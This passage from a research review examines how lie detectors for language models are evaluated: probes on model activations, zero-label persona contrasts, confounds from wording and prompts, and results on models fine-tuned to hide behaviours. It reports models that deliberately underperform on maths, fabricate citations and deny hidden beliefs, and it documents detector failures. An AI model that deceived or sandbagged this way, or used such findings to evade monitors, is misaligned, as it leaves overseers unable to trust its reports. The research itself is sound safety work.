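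Cross-validation gives every reply one score, but each fold's scores come from a different probe, and these probes may use different scales. A single AUROC computed from all the scores can therefore be lower than the AUROC within each fold. Suppose one fold has lies at 0.9 and 0.8 and honest replies at 0.6 and 0.5, while another has lies at 0.4 and 0.3 and honest replies at 0.2 and 0.1. Both folds have an AUROC of 1, but when the folds are pooled, lies score higher than honest replies in only 12 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

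A more extreme case arises when each fold is a single reply. A useless probe might always output the share of lies in its training data. With 50 lies and 50 honest replies, that share is 49/99 when the held-out reply is a lie and 50/99 when it is honest. Every lie therefore scores slightly below every honest reply, and the pooled AUROC is 0.

A fixed zero-label direction has the same scale in every fold, so pooling scores across folds puts only the supervised probe at a disadvantage. Researchers can avoid this by computing each detector's AUROC within each fold and averaging the results. Each fold then needs enough lies and honest replies, and AUROC is undefined in a fold without any lies. With ten folds, HP-KR's 139 lies from Llama would leave about 14 per fold. Researchers can also rescale each probe's scores by their mean and standard deviation on a shared control set, which needs no labels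 from the test fold.

Pooling groups with different shares of lies can also inflate a detector's score. Hopkins and colleagues found that models lied in more than 76% of replies in settings that rewarded pretending to be unable to do something, but in less than about 32% in settings that tested whether they would flatter the user. With equally many replies from two settings at exactly those rates, a detector that could only tell the settings apart would have an AUROC of 0.72, despite performing at chance within each setting. Balancing lies and truths overall removes this advantage only if each setting is balanced too.

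Asad and colleagues observed a smaller effect of this kind on DeceptionBench. They asked Qwen how firmly it could defend each answer and used low values as a sign of deception. The AUROC was 0.732 on answers to prompts that did not request falsehoods, and it rose to 0.793 when they added answers to prompts that did. They note that the combined figure partly measures which kind of prompt produced each answer.

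### Wearing out a validation set

Cross-validation becomes unreliable if researchers keep changing a detector in response to its scores, even when the folds are perfectly separated. They learn a little about the labels from each score, and this information adds up.

Suppose a validation set has 400 transcripts, half of them lies, and a team submits 100 sets of random guesses. Each set's accuracy will be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The team keeps the sets that score above 50%, reverses those that score below, and takes a majority vote for each transcript. The sets now average about 52% accuracy on the validation data, and the vote is about 65% accurate. On new transcripts, the vote would be about 50% accurate because the guesses contain no information about which transcripts are lies.

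Choosing among many similar detectors has the same effect as submitting random guesses, but on a smaller scale. During Aletheia's Quest, two researchers at EleutherAI and their coding agents produced about 290 detector modules in roughly a month. They used most of their leaderboard submissions to test hypotheses they had written down beforehand. This limits how freely they could reinterpret a score, but the labels could still influence their later choices.

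The team also trained more than ten linear probes, mostly differences of means fitted to the organisers' development data. Probes that looked promising on that data often fell towards chance or inverted on the leaderboard's data. When the team later ran the probes it still had on more datasets, each did very well on some and fell below chance on at least one. The problem is mainly that the probes don't transfer between datasets, which the team would have missed if it had kept using only the development set.

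A validation set also becomes less reliable for testing zero-label methods when their designers use its labelled results to revise prompts, roles or layers. The final test therefore needs data that has not informed any decision about either method, and ideally each method is run on it only once. It also helps to report how many variants of each method were tried, because the best of 300 supervised probes has had more chances to score well by luck than a zero-label direction fixed at the first attempt.

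## Checks that the score reflects deception and not wording or topic

The lies in any test set differ from the honest replies in more than honesty. They may use different phrases, answer different questions or follow different instructions, and a detector that responds to one of these differences can score well without detecting deception. A supervised probe can learn such a cue because training favours any feature that predicts the labels. A zero-label direction can also pick up a cue of this kind, because the prompts used to build it differ in several ways.

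A high score is weak evidence of what a direction represents. Al Zami and colleagues built a sycophancy contrast with no deceptive role on either side, yet its mean AUROC on Llama is 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the extended persona contrast, when HP-KR, the set of false denials of knowledge, is excluded.

Cross-validation within one dataset can't reveal that a detector relies on wording or topic instead of deception, because the same cue is just as useful in the held-out fold. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 95% of the lies and 5% of the honest replies. A detector that only recognizes the phrase will have an AUROC of about 0.95 in every fold. In a dataset where the proportions are reversed, its AUROC would be about 0.05.

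Testing a probe on held-out topics can reveal that it relies on a superficial cue only if that cue changes with the topic. Nyoma trained each probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.0 in all six combinations, but he acknowledges that the probes may have detected the prompt template instead of the deception.

### What the text gives away

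The simplest check is to predict the labels from the text alone. On HP-KR, a rule that flags every denial of knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916. The extended contrast scores 0.912 at layer 40, so recognizing denials could account for its whole score. The knowledge-denial contrast, which has a balanced accuracy of 0.910, does little more than recognize denials.

Researchers who don't know which phrase to suspect can train a classifier on word counts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) does this for sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear. Its text classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a reply and gives less weight to words that occur in many replies. On Gemma-3-12B-IT, the classifier had AUROCs of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for matters of opinion, 0.01 to 0.03 below a probe on the activations. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,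 its AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.84, 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe.

Grouping the replies by the text classifier's score and computing the probe's AUROC within each group would be more informative than the gap between the two detectors' overall AUROCs. A probe that only tracks the same words should fall to about 0.5 within each group. A small overall gap doesn't prove that the probe relies on words, since two detectors can have the same AUROC and catch different lies. The probe could also outperform the classifier by a wide margin without finding anything hidden, because word counts ignore word order and most of the meaning.

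Reply length is an even simpler baseline, and it did much worse than Glover's probes in his scenarios. Nyoma's padding test equalized prompt length, so it does not show whether the lies and honest replies differed in length.

A language model that reads the transcript is a much stronger text baseline because it can use context and its own knowledge, but it can't detect the lies in HP-KR. Moustafa and colleagues note that the benchmark's other detectors also tend to fail on new kinds of lie when the transcript doesn't reveal them. We would expect this if these detectors depended on cues in the text.

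*Telling FIBS* includes tests in which the lie is meant to be impossible to identify from the transcript alone. In one, the researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if all ten answers agree. They then add a hint that makes the model switch to another answer, and they filter out responses that mention the answer key, so that a judge sees the wrong answer but not the belief it contradicts.

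Another test uses answers by Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on politically censored subjects. Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't share the censorship, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness, and the researchers keep only answers above 90 or below 10. Since Haiku can assign these labels, a judge with the relevant knowledge could presumably detect the lies too. A good result would make it less likely that the probe relies on phrasing, but it wouldn't show that the activations contain more than a well-informed reader could infer from the answers.

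### Lies and honest replies with identical wording

HP-KR allows a stricter check because many of its lies have the same wording as its honest denials. A detector that responds only to the words of the reply can't separate them. Al Zami and colleagues compared each detector's AUROC on these replies with the AUROCs of 1,000 random directions. The last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of the random directions exceed.

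| Model | Lies / honest replies | Supervised probe | Published contrast | Knowledge-denial contrast | Extended contrast | Knowledge direction | Top 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 / 112 | 0.779 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494 / 729 | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.647 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 / 128 | 0.543 | 0.504 | 0.550 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
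| Gemma | 34 / 85 | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The researchers had to assemble the Qwen and Gemma sets from the benchmark's raw files, and the Gemma replies share only their opening sentence.

On Llama, the three persona contrasts do no better than many random directions. The extended and knowledge-denial contrasts have AUROCs above 0.91 on all of HP-KR, so most of their success there comes from the wording. On Mistral, however, the published contrast clearly outperforms the random directions.

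The knowledge direction does better than the random directions on three of the four models, but the evidence is strong only on Mistral. On Llama, the direction's 95% interval runs from 0.728 to 0.852, and the lower end is just below the random cutoff. The direction also doesn't clearly outperform the supervised probe trained on instructed pairs, which scores 0.779 without any labels from HP-KR. On Qwen the margin is 0.018, and Gemma's 34 lies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

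Researchers can also remove the wording from the detector instead of the data. Al Zami and colleagues scripted denials and assertions for the model, and took the difference between their mean activations as a wording direction *r*, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of the knowledge direction *k* that lies along it:

*k*′ = *k* − (*k* · *r*) *r*

This lowered the AUROC on Llama from 0.865 to 0.349 on the whole of HP-KR, but only from 0.793 to 0.792 on the identically worded replies. The knowledge direction's score therefore depended on wording on the full dataset but not on the identically worded replies.

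### Why random directions score far above 0.5

With 78 lies and 112 honest replies, sampling error gives a detector without any signal a standard error of

√((78 + 112 + 1) / (12 × 78 × 112)) = 0.043

Chance alone would therefore put the top 2.5% at about 0.58, well below the observed 0.733. The observed value is higher because the two groups of activations really differ, and many random directions pick up part of the difference.

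A random direction can partly separate the two groups, even though in a space of 8,192 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any particular difference between them. Activations tend to vary much more along some directions than others, so the few with the most variation can dominate the score. The score will partly separate the groups if they differ along those few.

Suppose the group means are 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the best possible direction has an AUROC of 0.86. The top 2.5% of random directions score at least 0.51 if the variation is spread equally over all 8,192 dimensions, and at least 0.74 if it is spread equally over only 10. Real activations don't have exactly 10 equal dimensions, but the example shows how a random direction can score 0.73 even with unlimited data.

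The extended contrast scores 0.721 on Llama, about five standard errors above 0.5, so it would pass an ordinary significance test. The comparison with random directions shows that a direction can score that high without any connection to deceptive roles, but it doesn't show what separates the two groups. A direction that scores within the random range may still respond to something relevant, and one that scores above it may respond to the topic.

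Topic could still explain the difference in scores even when the replies are identical, because the questions differ. A denial is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't, so no question can appear in both groups for the same model. The questions Llama can answer might be easier or come more often from one field. Matching the two groups of questions by field and difficulty would make this explanation less likely. Al Zami and colleagues consider their result consistent with a direction that tracks what the model knows, but they don't claim to have established this.

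### Contrasts between random roles

Random directions are also a weak comparison for a persona contrast, because any contrast between two groups of roles might outperform them. Al Zami and colleagues therefore drew 35 roles at random from a published collection of 274 and processed them the same way as their own. They then repeatedly divided these roles into groups of the original sizes and computed the contrast each time.

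| Measure on Llama | Extended contrast | Random roles, median | Random roles, top 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC on the five Liars' Bench datasets | 0.899 | 0.609 | 0.814 |
| AUROC on a separate set of Llama's own lies | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.955 |
| AUROC on HP-KR | 0.912 | 0.648 | 0.938 |
| Gain in the five-dataset mean from adding ten roles | 0.101 | −0.005 | 0.253 |

On the separate set of lies, a typical contrast between arbitrary roles already has an AUROC of 0.804. Without the comparison, a researcher might easily have taken that score as a success.

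The extended contrast's five-dataset mean is well above the random range, so the choice of honest and deceptive roles matters. But its score on HP-KR is within the random range, and about one in six random additions of ten roles raised the mean by as much as the researchers' additions. These results don't support the idea that the new roles helped because they concern knowledge. All the random contrasts come from one draw of 35 roles, so another draw might shift the cutoffs.

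### The unmodified model's activations

When a model has been fine-tuned to lie or keep a secret, the original model can serve as a control. It can process the same transcripts, but it lacks the secret or the trained habit of lying. If its activations also separate the lies from the honest replies, the text must contain a cue, and the detector's success on the fine-tuned model is no evidence that it detects the secret or the habit.

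Al Zami and colleagues applied this check to the knowledge direction, which they rebuilt inside each fine-tuned model. These are the AUROCs for Llama at layer 40, with the top 2.5% of random directions in brackets:

| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model's activations | Original model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender secret | 0.861 (0.824) | 0.629 |
| Soft trigger, greeting | 0.943 (0.922) | 0.937 (0.911) |
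| Soft trigger, time | 0.940 (0.870) | 0.937 (0.918) |

The original model doesn't lie in response to the soft trigger, yet its scores in the right-hand column are almost the same as those of the model that does. The knowledge direction evidently picks up something related to the trigger, which is visible in the prompt. Without this comparison, the soft-trigger results would look like the best evidence for the direction.

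The gender-secret model passes the check more convincingly. Its lies and its honest replies are both denials, so a probe can't tell them apart just by recognizing denials. Persona contrasts built on the original model perform near chance on the gender-secret model. The knowledge direction's AUROC falls from 0.861 to 0.629 when the original model processes the transcripts instead, which suggests that most of the signal depends on the fine-tuning.

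The result is still fragile. The lies and honest replies concern different topics, and fine-tuning may have made the model represent one of those topics more strongly. The original model's activations wouldn't show this change. The margin over the random directions is also only 0.037. On Mistral's gender-secret model, the same method scored 0.440, while the top random directions scored 0.765 or higher.

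This check also can't be used for most lies. When a model lies because of its prompt, there is no second version of the model without the secret.

### Truth and the expected answer

A probe may also track the answer the situation calls for instead of the truth. When a model is honest, these are the same, so honest examples can't show which one the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite value.

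Let *t* be the true bit and *a* the answer that the game prescribes. With allies, *a* = *t*, so a probe fitted to *t* on ally trials is exactly the same probe as one fitted to *a*. With rivals, *a* = 1 − *t*. Let *s*₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where *t* = 1, and *s*₀ its score on one where *t* = 0. As a detector of the truth, the probe has an AUROC of

*A*(truth) = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

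To score it as a detector of the prescribed answer, one swaps the two groups, because *a* = 1 exactly when *t* = 0:

*A*(prescribed) = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½ P(*s*₀ = *s*₁)

One of the two scores is higher or they are tied, so the probabilities add up to 1, and

*A*(truth) + *A*(prescribed) = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. A probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the truth, and the first probe's low AUROC does not show that the model had learned to hide or erase it.

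The equation doesn't determine whether a probe will follow the truth or the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Testing a probe on more ally trials can't show which it will follow either. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials with the same system prompt. On the rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

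The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples, which might explain some of its advantage. The probe might also be reading a stored copy of the bit, since the system prompt states it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In Gemma, the probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. However, none of the models reliably deceived rivals in that version.

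The usual pairs of honest and deceptive instructions have a related problem. Suppose a model lies at a rate *d*ₕ under the honest instruction and *d*𝒹 under the deceptive one, and each instruction accounts for half the data. The label "told to deceive" then agrees with the label "actually lied" in a share of the examples equal to

½ [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*𝒹]

If the model lies 2% of the time under the honest instruction and 90% under the deceptive one, with equal numbers of examples for each, then labels based on the instruction and labels based on whether the model lied agree on 94% of the examples. Only the remaining 6%, where the model disobeyed, can show whether a probe detects lying or the instruction, so this check can't be done on a dataset where the model always obeys.

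Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled deceptive examples, which the developers of a zero-label detector don't have. They can still script cases in which truth and expectation differ, but the scripts used for the knowledge direction don't fully separate the two. After an answerable question, the scripted denial is false and probably also not what the model would have said, so the direction might partly measure surprise. Surprise is a less likely explanation for the direction's results on HP-KR, because the model wrote those lies itself.

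### Falsehoods told in character

Role-play is a more natural way to separate truth from the expected answer, since a character may be expected to say false things. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They kept 1,486 questions that every model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant and wrongly in character, giving 8,916 replies.

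The checks covered eight earlier linear probes, one of them in two versions. In the first test, each probe scored every reply after the prompt that had produced it. A probe can pass this test by detecting the prompt instead of deception, because every false reply follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. In the second test, the true and false replies both followed the same persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicted the label.

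A third test checks whether a probe's score tracks compliance with instructions instead of truth. In one example, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets and the user asks for 7 + 6. The model's reply is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which follows the rule but is wrong. Other examples require round brackets, so bracket type alone doesn't predict the label. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

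| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructed pairs, logistic regression (Apollo probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructed pairs, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
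| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" falls from 0.901 to 0.328 when the prompts are the same, and the Apollo probe falls from 0.862 to 0.438. The two probes built from a single question also fail, even though they need no labelled replies, so avoiding labels doesn't protect a detector from these cues. The sign of the deception question came from earlier test results, so that probe isn't fully zero-label.

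Placing a reply after a prompt that didn't produce it could itself disturb a probe. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both replies after the assistant prompt instead. The did-you-lie probe then scored 0.991, so the mismatch alone doesn't explain its failure.

Validation on the training data would not have exposed these problems. For the Apollo probe, layer 4 scored best in this validation, but its AUROC was 0.645 with the original prompts and 0.472 with the same persona prompt. The researchers instead used layer 22, which they chose using a separate role-play dataset.

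For their own probe, they add training examples in which the system prompt tells the model to answer a factual question incorrectly. These examples include both right and wrong answers, labeled by whether they are true, so the label can no longer be predicted from obedience to the instruction or from likelihood (how probable the model finds a reply). The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since its training removed obedience as a cue. Its 0.976 on the persona replies is better evidence, because it never trained on such personas.

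Passing tests for known cues doesn't prove that a probe's score reflects deception. On Gemma 4 31B, the did-you-lie probe scored at least 0.99 on the compliance test and on similar tests for likelihood and the persona's stated beliefs, but only 0.171 when both replies had the same persona prompt. Some other cue must be responsible, and the researchers don't know what it is.

These results measure whether a probe detects falsehoods, which is not quite the same as detecting deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They argue that such a statement can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for making it. But a user who asked the model to play a flat-earther isn't necessarily deceived by its claims, and a deception detector would arguably be right not to flag them. A low AUROC in the table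 therefore means the probe ranks falsehoods badly, and it isn't a false alarm rate.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* gives direct evidence of false alarms. Its standard probe flagged many harmless examples in which the model was writing fiction. The researchers found these by reading individual examples and give no false-alarm rate. They suspect that the probe's direction may not be directly related to strategic deception.

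A detector that ignored everything said in character would miss real deception, because a role can require it. In one of the same paper's examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who may omit or downplay information, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. A false answer would mislead the executive within the scenario. A useful test would include both deceptive replies like this one and harmless fiction, and report how many of each the detector flags.

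## What the direct comparisons have found

Whether zero-label detectors beat supervised probes depends largely on the probes' training data. In the fullest comparison so far, Al Zami and colleagues compared their zero-label directions with three kinds of supervised probe: probes trained on one other dataset, a probe trained on all the other datasets together, and a probe trained on instructed pairs or on the model's own labelled replies. None of these probes uses labels from the target dataset, so their performance is not an upper bound for zero-label directions. Unless another layer is given, the results below are for each model's middle layer, which the researchers chose in advance.

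### Against probes trained on one other dataset

The table compares single-dataset probes with the extended persona contrast on all four models. Each score is the average AUROC for training on one dataset and testing on another.

| Model | Single-dataset probes | Extended persona contrast | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.732 | 0.916 | +0.184 (0.172 to 0.195) |
| Gemma | 0.746 | 0.921 | +0.175 (0.166 to 0.184) |
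| Mistral | 0.716 | 0.810 | +0.094 (0.082 to 0.105) |
| Qwen | 0.559 | 0.453 | −0.106 (−0.116 to −0.094) |

On Llama, the contrast did better on all six test sets. Its smallest lead was 0.125, on the convincing game, and its largest was 0.328, on HP-KR, the set of false denials of knowledge. Its HP-KR score mostly reflects the wording of the replies, but the contrast still led 0.917 to 0.758 without HP-KR.

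HP-KR also accounts for much of the failure on Qwen. The contrast's AUROC on HP-KR is 0.187, so training on that dataset reverses the direction's sign for the other three. If the direction had kept its original sign, the contrast would have averaged 0.517 over Qwen's four datasets, still below 0.559. Without HP-KR, the contrast is slightly ahead, 0.627 to 0.608, but this comparison covers only three datasets and the researchers give no interval for the difference.

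The selected detector adds the knowledge direction, which made no clear difference on Llama (0.922), improved the score on Mistral (0.841) and Qwen (0.514), and lowered it on Gemma (0.860). The selected detector also beats the single-dataset probes on every model except Qwen.

### Against probes with broader or more relevant training data

Someone with several labelled datasets would normally train on all of them. On Llama, a probe trained on the other five datasets together averaged 0.850, below the contrast's 0.916. But when Al Zami and colleagues left out HP-KR, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.915 for the probe and 0.917 for the contrast. The contrast's lead over this probe therefore depends on HP-KR, the dataset where its score is hardest to attribute to lie detection. Still, matching a probe trained on several labelled datasets is a good result for a direction built without any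 labelled lies.

The next table compares the zero-label detectors with the base probe, which was trained on instructed pairs at the same layer. It also includes a probe trained on the model's own replies, which the UK AI Security Institute labelled by comparing them with the model's beliefs. These replies exist only for Llama and Gemma. The scores are mean AUROCs over each model's Liars' Bench datasets. The sign of each zero-label direction was fixed in advance.

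| Model | Base probe | Probe trained on own replies | Extended contrast | Selected detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.778 | 0.878 | 0.899 | 0.906 |
| Gemma | 0.783 | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.847 |
| Mistral | 0.766 | – | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| Qwen | 0.498 | – | 0.441 | 0.533 |

The selected detector has a higher mean score than the base probe on all four models, although both are near chance on Qwen. On Llama, nearly all of the zero-label detectors' lead comes from insider trading, where the base probe scores 0.338 and the extended contrast 0.980. On the other four datasets, the base probe averages 0.889 and the contrast 0.879. A user who knew that the base probe inverts on insider trading might therefore prefer it on the other datasets, but would need labels to discover the inversion.

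Training the supervised probe on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, about half of them lies, raised its mean AUROC by 0.100. The extended contrast still had a higher mean AUROC, but only by 0.021 (interval 0.006 to 0.035). Although the probe ranked replies better after this training, its balanced accuracy at the Alpaca threshold rose only from 0.626 to 0.630, compared with 0.694 for the contrast.

The results differ at the earlier layer that Liars' Bench uses. At that layer in Llama, the contrast scores higher than the probe trained on Llama's own replies, 0.887 to 0.782. At the corresponding layer in Gemma, the same kind of probe scores higher than the contrast, 0.802 to 0.591.

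### On held-out replies

Al Zami and colleagues used HP-KR to develop the new roles and the knowledge direction, so they also tested their detectors on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers from Llama, taken from the UK AI Security Institute's collection. The system prompts for these responses appear nowhere else in the study.

| Detector | AUROC on Llama's held-out replies |
|---|---|
| Extended contrast | 0.977 |
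| Base probe | 0.971 |
| Selected detector | 0.960 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.899 |

The researchers treat the contrast and the base probe as tied because the interval for their difference runs from 0.000 to 0.013. The base probe beats the selected detector by 0.011 (interval 0.003 to 0.020). These lies seem easy to detect, since the two best detectors each order at least 97% of pairs correctly. They may also suit the base probe, because its training examples vary the system prompt.

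On Gemma's held-out replies, the base probe scored 0.932 and the selected detector scored 0.625. Half of the selected detector's score comes from the knowledge direction, which ranked these replies in the wrong order more often than not (AUROC 0.236). This result counts against adding the knowledge direction on Gemma, but it doesn't show how well the extended contrast would have done alone.

### The frozen test in Aletheia's Quest

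Al Zami and colleagues used a test from Aletheia's Quest that they had no part in designing. They fixed their protocol before reading any test replies and named the selected detector as their main entry. They analysed only eight of the ten held-out datasets because they had no access to the fine-tuned models behind the other two. The last column gives the AUROC that 2.5% of random directions exceed.

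| Dataset | Selected detector | Extended contrast | Base probe | Top 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoblast | 0.189 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.778 |
| Harm | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.821 | 0.800 |
| Gender secret, female | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.895 | 0.852 |
| Gender secret, male | 0.798 | 0.714 | 0.814 | 0.813 |
| Blood on the Clocktower, a bluffing game | 0.604 | 0.491 | 0.505 | 0.625 |
| Animal welfare | 0.786 | 0.616 | 0.783 | 0.727 |
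| Hallucinated citations | 0.408 | 0.683 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Self-promotion | 0.818 | 0.856 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| Mean | 0.657 | 0.705 | 0.784 | |

Among the competition's 30 published entries, rescored on the same eight datasets, the selected detector would have ranked 16th, the extended contrast 11th and the base probe 5th. The supervised probe beat the extended contrast on six of the eight datasets. Its average lead is 0.079, but the lead varies so much across datasets that a paired *t*-test gives *t* = 2.27, just short of the 5% cutoff of 2.36. This is fairly strong evidence against zero-label probes being better in general, and weaker evidence that the supervised probe would win on a new collection of datasets.

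None of the three did very well. The base probe scored above the random cutoff on six datasets, but by less than 0.01 on three of them. The extended contrast scored above the cutoff on only two.

The selected detector inverted on Echoblast and on hallucinated citations, and the knowledge direction again seems to be responsible. That direction alone scored 0.206 and 0.239 on these datasets, while the extended contrast stayed above 0.5 on both. The Echoblast result is less certain than the others. A preliminary check failed because development replies attributed to the fine-tuned model looked like the original model's output, and the researchers accepted the test data based only on the text of the replies.

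The main test excluded the tokens in which a model reasons before replying. The researchers included them in a secondary condition they had specified in advance, and the selected detector's score rose to 0.758 (7th) and the extended contrast's to 0.799 (3rd). One plausible reason is that a model's reasoning sometimes contains its decision to lie. The contrast's 0.799 can't be compared directly with the base probe's 0.784, which is for replies without reasoning.

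### Inversions in both kinds of detector

The supervised probes that EleutherAI reran after the competition were just as unstable. All five had a statistically significant inversion on at least one of the team's 28 datasets, which cover factual lies, kept secrets, deliberate underperformance and concealment by agents.

A single inversion among so many datasets could easily be due to chance. In 28 independent tests, a probe with no signal would show at least one inversion significant at the usual 5% level about half the time. But EleutherAI also describe several cases in which deceptive examples systematically scored lower than honest ones, which is hard to attribute to chance.

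In tests by Al Zami and colleagues, supervised probes and zero-label directions sometimes failed on different models. On Gemma fine-tuned to answer falsely after a greeting, the extended contrast scored 0.101 and the base probe 0.845. On Mistral fine-tuned to answer falsely after a mention of time, the extended contrast scored 0.929 and the base probe 0.275. Because the triggers are visible in the prompts, the high scores aren't good evidence of lie detection. The low scores still show that neither approach reliably avoids inversions.

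Because of these failures, EleutherAI used only one linear probe in its final entry. It compared replies in which a model obeyed an instruction to lie with replies in which the model stayed honest despite the same instruction. EleutherAI used the probe only if the transcript contained tool use and a judge model had found no factual claims to check.

### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests a prompt leads the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on such lies also work when a model has learned to lie through fine-tuning. They compared four detectors:

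- the Apollo probe
- their did-you-lie probe, read at the model's yes-or-no answer
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions
- GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, reading the reply and the reasoning before it

The first three are supervised, but without target labels. The study includes no zero-label direction.

Cooney and colleagues built a test set for prompted lies from about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, using 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to have higher balanced accuracy on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general capability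 index.

The researchers then trained 13 models with hidden behaviours, based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. Some fabricate citations when asked about AI safety, for instance, and others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. To make each model, they described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected replies under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 edit the replies lightly, and fine-tuned the model on the edited replies without the prompt. The resulting model reasons about its hidden behaviour but denies it when asked.

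The researchers required the reasoning to show the contradictory belief, and they also checked some of these beliefs on unfamiliar tasks. Models trained to deny a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

The table gives the median scores on these models beside those for prompted lies by the original models.

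| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Thresholds explain part of the fall in balanced accuracy, but the AUROCs fell too, so the detectors also became worse at ranking the replies. The researchers had retrained every supervised detector on each fine-tuned model, so the drop didn't come from reusing a direction fitted to the original model. The judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favours it because the researchers selected lies where the model's reasoning revealed its belief and then let the judge read that reasoning.

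Fine-tuning isn't the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the gender-secret behaviour in the original models, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had balanced accuracies near chance. These two detectors apparently perform poorly on this kind of lie whether it comes from fine-tuning or prompting. The did-you-lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop.

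For supervised probes, the drop is a failure to transfer from their training data. The Apollo probe was trained on simple factual statements, and the did-you-lie probe on questions about which country a city is in. Neither was trained on labelled lies about the hidden behaviours. The results show that a probe's success on prompted lies is poor evidence that it will detect lies a model has been trained to tell. The activations may still contain the necessary information, since a probe trained on labelled lies about the hidden behaviours might do much better.

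Zero-label detectors have the same problem if they are also built from prompts, as persona contrasts are. Five of the competition's eight datasets (the two gender secrets, animal welfare, citations and self-promotion) come from models with hidden behaviours like those Cooney and colleagues studied. Over these five, the base probe averages 0.836, the extended contrast 0.729 and the selected detector 0.716. This indirect evidence gives no reason to think that building a detector without labels protects it from the drop. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

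### Whether broader data helps

More varied training data can help supervised probes transfer. On Llama, pooling five datasets raised their average from 0.732 to 0.850. But when Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of all three, the mixture was not the best training data for any of the four test sets. They sampled 1,000 examples in total, so the mixture may have contained too few of each type. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a more varied set of instructed pairs, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

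These results are compatible if probe performance depends on the variety of settings in which models lie. Five datasets with different motives and formats make it harder for a probe to rely on a cue found in only one of them. When a dataset just adds more ways of instructing a model to lie, the probe can still use the instruction as a cue.

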